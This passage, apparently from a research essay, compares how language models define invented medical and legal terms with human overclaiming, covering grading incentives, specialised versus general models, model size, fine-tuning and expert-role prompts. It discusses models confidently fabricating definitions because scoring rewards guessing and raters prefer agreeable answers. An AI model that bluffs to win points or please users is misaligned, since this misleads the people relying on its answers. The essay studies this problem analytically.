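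| Points for a wrong answer | Model that abstains when unsure | Model that always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 76 |
| −1 | 70 | 52 |
| −3 | 70 | 4 |

Under the usual grading, the model that made 24 false statements wins. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A guess with probability p of being right then has this expected score:

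p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t, so guessing pays only when the model is confident enough. A threshold of 50 per cent gives a penalty of 1, and one of 75 per cent a penalty of 3. (The paper prints 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Guessing can still earn points on average, even though no definition of a foil can be right, because the model may not be able to tell a foil from an obscure real term. If it gives a strange medical term a 50 per cent chance of being real, and would describe it correctly a fifth of the time if it were, a guess would earn 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" would earn nothing. If the benchmark also contained foils and gave a point for rejecting them, replying that no such term exists would be the better choice, earning 0.5 points on average.

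Human raters, whose judgements developers use in training, can add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that they prefer replies that agree with them. When a user asks what an invented term means, agreeing with the user includes accepting that the term exists. This could be one reason models hallucinate more when a question presupposes that something exists.

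Kalai and colleagues are right about what current tests reward, but they did not train the same model under two grading rules to measure how much the rule matters. Grading is one influence among several, since developers can also train models to abstain. Google included examples that encourage refusals when it trained Gemma 2, and some models in the study of names declined often while others never did.

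Kalai and colleagues compare models with students who bluff in exams. The comparison fits overclaiming questionnaires less well, because respondents aren't penalized for saying they have never heard of a term. Models may carry a habit of guessing from training into conversations that nobody grades. People might likewise carry one over from school, but this is only a conjecture. Someone who sincerely feels that she knows "meta-toxins" would claim to know the term even without a reward.

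### How far the analogy goes

The best-supported similarity between people and models is that familiar parts can make something new seem known. In people, Reder and Ritter showed by experiment that familiar numbers can make a new problem feel known. In Claude, the name Karpathy was enough to trigger an answer about his papers. However, Gemma's internal signal marked "20 Angry Men" as unknown despite its familiar words. A direct test would use foils that follow a single pattern, half made from common words and half from rare ones, and ask about all of them in the same way.

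The parallel with accessibility is weaker. A model explaining "levamisole dermatitis" clearly uses what it has learned about the drug and about skin disease, much as a person draws on what she knows about toxins. But Koriat's account concerns why people think they know something, not where they find the material for an answer. Anthropic's researchers separate the two in the Karpathy case, suggesting that the recognised name lets the model start answering and that its knowledge of Karpathy's field then makes the guess plausible. If accessibility worked in models as it does in people, a foil that brought up more related material should also make the model more likely to answer at all.

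None of these studies shows that models experience a feeling of knowing. At most, a known-name signal plays a similar role, because it arises before the model recalls facts and may affect whether the model answers.

There is even less evidence that a model reasons "I know finance, so I probably know this finance term". In Anthropic's explanation, features for familiar topics as well as familiar names can suppress the tendency to decline, but its examples concern the names of people. A model can also recognise a name without estimating how much it knows about a field. Ferrando and colleagues caution that a model may be aware of which names it knows without having other forms of self-knowledge.

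Researchers could adapt the experiment in which people claimed to know more invented finance terms when the real terms on the list were well known. They would ask a model about ten easy or ten obscure finance terms, and then about "reversed index", which is invented. If the easy list led to more false definitions, the model might have inferred that it knows finance, but it might also have continued a run of confident answers. Ten easy questions about cooking would produce the same run without suggesting any knowledge of finance. Researchers would have reason to look for self-inference only if the easy finance list had a larger effect than the cooking list. They would still have to rule out that the finance terms had made "reversed index" look like a normal part of the field.

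## Whether domain knowledge makes language models more susceptible

People who know more about a subject overclaim slightly less in it, while people who feel more expert in it overclaim more. The same distinction applies to language models. A developer can increase a model's knowledge of one field, such as medicine or law, by training it further on that field's texts to make a domain-specialised model. A developer or user can also just tell a model that it is an expert. Researchers have tested a few specialised models with invented terms, but apparently nobody has yet published a test of whether telling a model it is an expert makes it accept more of them.

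### Specialised models and their general counterparts

Jung and Gonen compared three specialised models with general models of the same family and size. They used 1,102 invented medical terms and 725 invented legal terms from PhantomBench and averaged the hallucination rates over questions about existence, meaning, date and place.

| Field | General model | Hallucination rate | Specialised model | Hallucination rate |
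|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B | 90.1% | MedGemma 4B | 47.2% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B | 66.8% | BioMistral 7B | 76.0% |
| Law | Mistral 7B | 63.8% | SaulLM 7B | 89.7% |

They had expected specialised models to be better at recognising that a term from their field does not exist. MedGemma was much better than its general counterpart, but BioMistral was somewhat worse and SaulLM much worse. The test used enough terms that chance in their selection cannot explain these gaps of 9 to 43 points. However, three pairs of models, two of which share a general model, are too few to establish what specialisation usually does.

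MedGemma also had an unusually bad starting point. Gemma 3 4B accepted nine invented terms in ten, so almost any change to its training was likely to help. MedGemma still did far worse than some general models. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no medical specialisation, had average acceptance rates of about 11, 15 and 4 per cent on the three medical sources from which Jung and Gonen drew the 1,102 terms. How a developer trains a family of models evidently matters more than whether medical texts are later added to the training.

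None of the three comparisons isolates the effect of knowledge. Further training changes a model's habits as well as its knowledge, and the habit of abstaining is fairly fragile. Medical articles and legal judgments almost never contain a term followed by an admission that the writer doesn't know it. A model trained to continue such texts may become less likely to abstain on any subject, whatever it learns about medicine or law. Developers of specialised models may also add their own sample conversations to the training, which could make the model more or less likely to abstain.

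The specialised models may not contain much more domain knowledge than the general ones, which are trained on huge amounts of web text that probably includes a good deal of medicine. Jung and Gonen did not test the models' medical or legal knowledge, so their results only relate false claims to whether a model is labelled as specialised.

They also report no results for the specialised models on real terms, in the main text or the appendices. This makes it impossible to calculate discrimination (d′) or bias (c). The next table shows how much depends on the missing figures. It supposes a hit rate for each general model, and then gives the hit rate at which the specialised model would separate real terms from invented ones exactly as well. (All the hit rates are invented.)

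| Pair | General model's hit rate, supposed | Specialised model's hit rate for the same d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 and MedGemma | 98% | 76% |
| Mistral and BioMistral | 90% | 94% |
| Mistral and SaulLM | 90% | 99% |

If MedGemma explained 76 per cent of real medical terms, its whole advantage over Gemma 3 would come from greater caution. If it explained 95 per cent, it would be much better at telling real terms from invented ones. BioMistral would need to explain only four percentage points more of the real terms than Mistral for its higher hallucination rate to reflect only a greater readiness to answer. That is quite possible for a model trained on medical texts. SaulLM would have to explain almost every real legal term for the same to be true, so it is more likely that it is worse at telling real terms from invented ones.

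Jung and Gonen did not publish results for the specialised models on invented terms from other fields. BioMistral and SaulLM both derive from Mistral 7B, so a simple check would be to give each model the other's test. If SaulLM also accepted many more invented medical terms than Mistral does, its training probably weakened abstention in general. If the problem were confined to legal terms, that would suggest it came from something SaulLM had learned about law.

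### Invented terms made of familiar medical words

The results for general models give an indirect clue to how knowledge of a field could increase false claims. One medical source, a collection of disease names, yielded invented terms that combine real medical words, such as "hemophilia lymphoma" and "myelopathy carcinomas". Another yielded single blended words, such as "Clutterine" and "Convulorrhea". When asked what the terms meant, all six models that Jung and Gonen tested on the whole benchmark hallucinated more often on the disease names, in 47 per cent of replies on average, compared with 22 per cent for the other set.

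Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since "hemophilia lymphoma", like "levamisole dermatitis", suggests a meaning. But the gap also appeared when the question was only whether the term existed, with average rates of 22 and 10 per cent. Familiar medical words apparently make a model more likely to accept an invented disease.

Those words can have this effect only if the model has learned them. Medical training could therefore make "hemophilia lymphoma" seem more familiar, just as knowing a little biology can make "meta-toxins" seem familiar to people. It could also help the model recognise that the term is made up, by teaching it that haemophilia is a bleeding disorder, that lymphoma is a cancer, and that doctors do not normally join the two in one name. Which effect is stronger may depend on how much the model learns. The two sets of terms differ in length and in the kind of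 thing they name, so the comparison only suggests that familiar words are responsible.

### Larger models

Larger models generally remember more facts than smaller ones, so size is a rough proxy for general knowledge rather than knowledge of one field. Jung and Gonen tested five sizes of Qwen 3 and two of Llama 3 on 1,060 invented terms and 1,200 invented entities. The table shows hallucination rates in per cent, and the averages cover all four kinds of question.

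| Model | Terms: existence | Terms: meaning | Terms: average | Entities: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 16.8 | 22.8 | 15.3 | 27.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4.1 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 19.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 | 5.3 | 12.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8 | 13.7 | 9.6 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 11.3 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.9 | 50.9 | 22.3 | 21.0 |

Qwen's averages fall steadily up to 14 billion parameters and then rise. The 32B model is about as bad as the smallest one on entities. Llama's averages double for terms and quadruple for entities from the 8B model to the 70B model.

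The larger models recognised invented terms about as well as the smaller ones, and did worse mainly on questions that presupposed the terms were real. Llama 3 70B did slightly better than the 8B model when asked whether terms existed, but explained nearly twice as many invented terms when asked what they meant. Qwen 3 32B was almost as good as the 14B model at judging whether terms existed, but its rate of overclaiming when asked where they came from was 14.1 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent for the 14B model. A model with more knowledge has more material for an answer, so it may accept the premise of such a question more readily. This would fit the accessibility account of the feeling of knowing, but several other explanations would also fit the results.

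One possible explanation is that the larger models have a lower threshold for answering. The two 8B models abstained fairly often even on common real concepts, but Jung and Gonen did not ask Llama 3 70B or Qwen 3 32B about any. If the larger models also explain many more real terms, they could have a higher hallucination rate without being worse at telling real terms from invented ones. Assistant training could also explain the difference. Developers often train the small models in a family to imitate the large ones, so models with the same name but different sizes may have learned to abstain in different ways. Llama 3 has also had several releases. The sudden change between 14B and 32B looks more like the effect of a different training procedure than of a gradual increase in knowledge, though two families are too few to tell.

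### General and medical models on other tests

A widely repeated finding is that general models hallucinate less about medicine than medical models do. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports as its most counterintuitive result that the median general model gave hallucination-free answers 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 51.3 per cent for the median medical model.

The figures come from a comparison of seven general models and four medical ones on seven tasks. Some tasks, such as recalling the title of a real article from its number in a medical database, have little to do with overclaiming. In the task closest to a test with foils, models have to recognise made-up medical questions, but the medians combine its results with those from the other tasks.

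The general model did better than the medical one in 27 of the 28 possible pairings, which gives a p value of .012. The imaging paper reports a p value below .001, but a test that ranks 11 models cannot produce a value that small. Four models can occupy 330 different sets of places in a ranking of 11, so even if all four medical models came last, the two-sided p value would be 2/330, or about .006.

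The choice of models is a more serious problem than the p value. The general models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest available when Google released it in 2025, which scored 87.6 per cent without special prompting. Medical models such as MedGemma scored between 28.6 and 61.9 per cent. Gemini is almost certainly far larger than any of the medical models and had much more assistant training, and either difference could explain the gap. MedGemma did worse than the leading general models in this comparison but much better than its own general counterpart, Gemma 3, on PhantomBench. A hospital choosing a model can use the comparison with Gemini, but isolating the effect of medical training requires the comparison with Gemma 3.

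*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* argues that overall performance does not explain the gap, because the medical models scored 88.7 per cent on it and the general models 85.2, a difference that could be due to chance. With so few models, however, a real difference could easily go undetected. The paper suggests that training on narrow clinical texts gives a model strong expectations about its field, while broad training leaves it with a better sense of its own uncertainty. This is plausible, but the comparison does not test it, since the models differ in much more than the breadth of their training.

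*MedHallu* (2025) tested whether models can detect hallucinations written by others, using 10,000 medical questions, each paired with a false answer produced for the test. When the researchers supplied the relevant medical knowledge with the question, general models could do better than medical ones. Supplying this knowledge removes most of the benefit a specialised model gets from having memorised medicine, so the task mainly requires comparing an answer with a text. False answers that were close to the truth were the hardest to detect. Letting models reply "not sure" improved their precision, the share of answers they called hallucinated that really were. As with a cautionary prompt, the gain may come from declining doubtful cases rather than from better judgement.

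### Training on new facts

Specialised models may hallucinate more because of how models learn new facts. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. The examples were questions the model had to answer from memory, and the researchers varied the proportion that introduced facts it didn't already know.

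The model learned the examples with new facts much more slowly than the others. Its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly with the number of new examples it learned. This suggests that a developer could avoid much of the harm by stopping training before the model learns the new examples, though that would defeat the purpose of teaching it a new field. The researchers conclude that models acquire facts mostly in their initial training, and that fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts more efficiently.

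The hallucinations in this experiment were wrong answers to questions about real things, and the researchers studied how well the model still used its earlier knowledge. A model could get worse at that and still reject "Clutterine". Still, the result gives a reason to expect trouble when a developer fine-tunes a model on unfamiliar medical facts. It is better evidence of a cause than the comparison of MedGemma with Gemini, because the researchers varied the proportion of new facts themselves.

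*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises later work on the reasons. According to a 2024 analysis, when a fine-tuned model cannot answer a question, its reply imitates the replies to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on questions about rare drugs it has never encountered, each followed by a confident definition. The model learns the definitions, but it also learns to give confident definitions for unfamiliar drug names. When a user later asks about an invented drug, the model confidently defines it. If the developer had paired some of the unfamiliar names with "I don't know of this drug", the model would have had a better example to imitate.

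A 2025 study found that after a model learned new facts, it became more likely to give them as answers even where they were irrelevant. For example, a model that had just learned about a new skin condition might mention it in a reply about an unrelated invented disease.

One proposed remedy is to fine-tune a model only on facts it already knows. This suits teaching a model to answer in a certain style, but it is little use for specialisation, which usually aims to add knowledge. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* also notes that earlier studies mostly used questions answered from memory and mixed several types of knowledge in training. Their results may not apply to a model that learns from whole medical articles.

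*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) followed models as they learned facts about individual people. Hallucination, here meaning overconfidence in wrong predictions, appeared at the same time as knowledge. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on new individuals, performance on the old ones dropped quickly, while the new facts took much longer to learn. The models' misplaced confidence about the new individuals had to fade first, and they lost old knowledge in the meantime. Mixing old facts into the new training data, known as replay, only partly prevented the loss.

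A language model that gains domain knowledge somewhat resembles the students who claimed to know more invented finance terms after an introductory course, since both become more confident about unfamiliar things as they learn. But the students' claims about their own subject rose much more than the comparison class's, whereas a model that has learned to answer every unfamiliar question might do so in all fields. The model may also forget facts and then fail to detect that an invented term conflicts with them.

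### Telling a model that it is an expert

Researchers raised people's sense of their own expertise by giving them an easy quiz. The nearest equivalent for a model seems to be an instruction such as "You are a leading cardiologist", which users and developers often write. An experiment could ask a model about the same invented terms with and without the instruction.

The comparison of general and medical models came fairly close to testing this question. In one condition, the researchers added instructions before each question. These included telling the model to act as a knowledgeable medical expert, avoid assumptions and not fabricate content. The instructions reduced hallucinations in several models, but the warnings against assumptions and fabrication could have caused the reduction while the expert role had no effect or even increased hallucinations. The questions were also not built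 around invented terms.

Giving a model an expert role could make it more or less likely to explain a nonexistent term. In training text, a cardiologist asked about a heart condition usually explains it, so a model playing a cardiologist may explain an invented condition too. But a cardiologist is also the person most likely to say that no such condition exists, and the model could imitate that instead. Which response it imitates may depend on how often experts reject a term in its training text, which is probably not very often.

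The role could also change a reply's tone without changing whether the model treats the term as real. Asked about "levamisole dermatitis", a model without the instruction might offer the obvious meaning as a guess, which counts as an abstention. A model playing a dermatologist might state the same guess as a fact, which would be scored as a hallucination. Questions about whether the term exists would be less sensitive to tone.

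A role also differs from self-perceived expertise. The easy quiz raised people's ratings of their own knowledge, but a model given the role of a cardiologist may write like one and still give the same estimate of how many cardiology questions it can answer. An experimenter should therefore ask the model to predict its score on a quiz of real terms, with and without the role. If the prediction doesn't change, a rise in false claims would be an effect of role-playing and only loosely comparable to the human finding.

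Another way to imitate the human experiments is to surround the invented term with familiar ones. The closest study is *Multi-model assurance analysis*, in which Omar and colleagues placed fabricated tests, signs and conditions among ordinary clinical details. They gave six models 300 cases, each in a short and a long version with the same medical content.

The design shows whether models elaborate on an invented detail in a realistic setting, but not whether the familiar details around it make that more likely. Testing that would have required replacing the familiar tests and signs in some cases with real but obscure ones. The long versions do not help, because they add only words. In the orthodontic audit, invented details and invented subjects led to serious errors about equally often. This does not support the idea that models accept an invented term more readily when familiar details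 surround it, but the two groups of questions also differed in other ways.

### A test that would answer both questions

A single experiment could separate knowledge from the expert role. It would use a small model, because the experimenter has to train several copies, and would proceed as follows:

1. Take a base model that has had no assistant training, and make two copies. Train one on medical texts and the other on the same amount of general text.
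2. Give both copies identical assistant training, including the same examples of abstention.
3. Give both a quiz on medicine and law, to confirm that the medical copy knows more medicine and about as much law as the other.
4. Ask both about real and invented terms from medicine and law, once with a neutral instruction and once with one that tells the model it is an expert physician.

The second copy is trained on general text in the first step because any further training could weaken a model's later behaviour. Without it, the experimenter could not tell the effect of medical text from the effect of more training. The invented terms must not occur in either set of texts, and the real terms should include rare ones. The neutral instruction should also give the model a role, such as an experienced gardener, so that the two instructions differ only in the expertise they assign. Neither instruction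 should ask for confidence or warn about fabrication.

The experimenter should ask each copy whether a term exists as well as what it means. The experimenter should also repeat the training several times from different random starting points, because two models trained in the same way can differ somewhat in how often they abstain. Testing one model on a thousand invented terms would estimate its hallucination rate to within about three percentage points, but it would not show whether another training run would give the same result.

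Invented figures show what hallucination rates would match the findings in people.

| Invented terms from | Extra training | Neutral role | Expert physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | General | 30% | 42% |
| Medicine | Medical | 25% | 33% |
| Law | General | 30% | 31% |
| Law | Medical | 30% | 31% |

In this pattern, the expert role increases false claims about medicine, much as the easy quiz led people to claim they knew more invented places. The role barely changes false claims about law, which is consistent with people overclaiming specifically in the topic where they felt expert. Medical training modestly reduces false claims about medicine. The reduction is larger with the expert role (nine points) than without it (five points), just as knowledge protected people most when they considered themselves experts. The results on real terms would show whether the role changed the model's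 threshold for claiming to know a term or its ability to tell real terms from invented ones, which the human experiments leave open.

If medical training instead raised false claims about both medicine and law while d′ stayed the same, it would have made the model more likely to answer in general, which is one possible reading of the results for BioMistral. If false claims rose only in medicine, and mostly for terms like "hemophilia lymphoma" that contain real medical words, the model would resemble a beginner who has just learned a framework and to whom almost any medical phrase seems to fit it. If the expert role raised claims to know both real and invented terms in both fields, the model would probably have treated the role as an instruction to answer everything.

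The experimenter could also save a copy of the model at several points during its medical training, give each copy the same assistant training, and test them all. This would show whether false claims first rise, as they did among students after an introductory course, and then fall once the model knows the field well.
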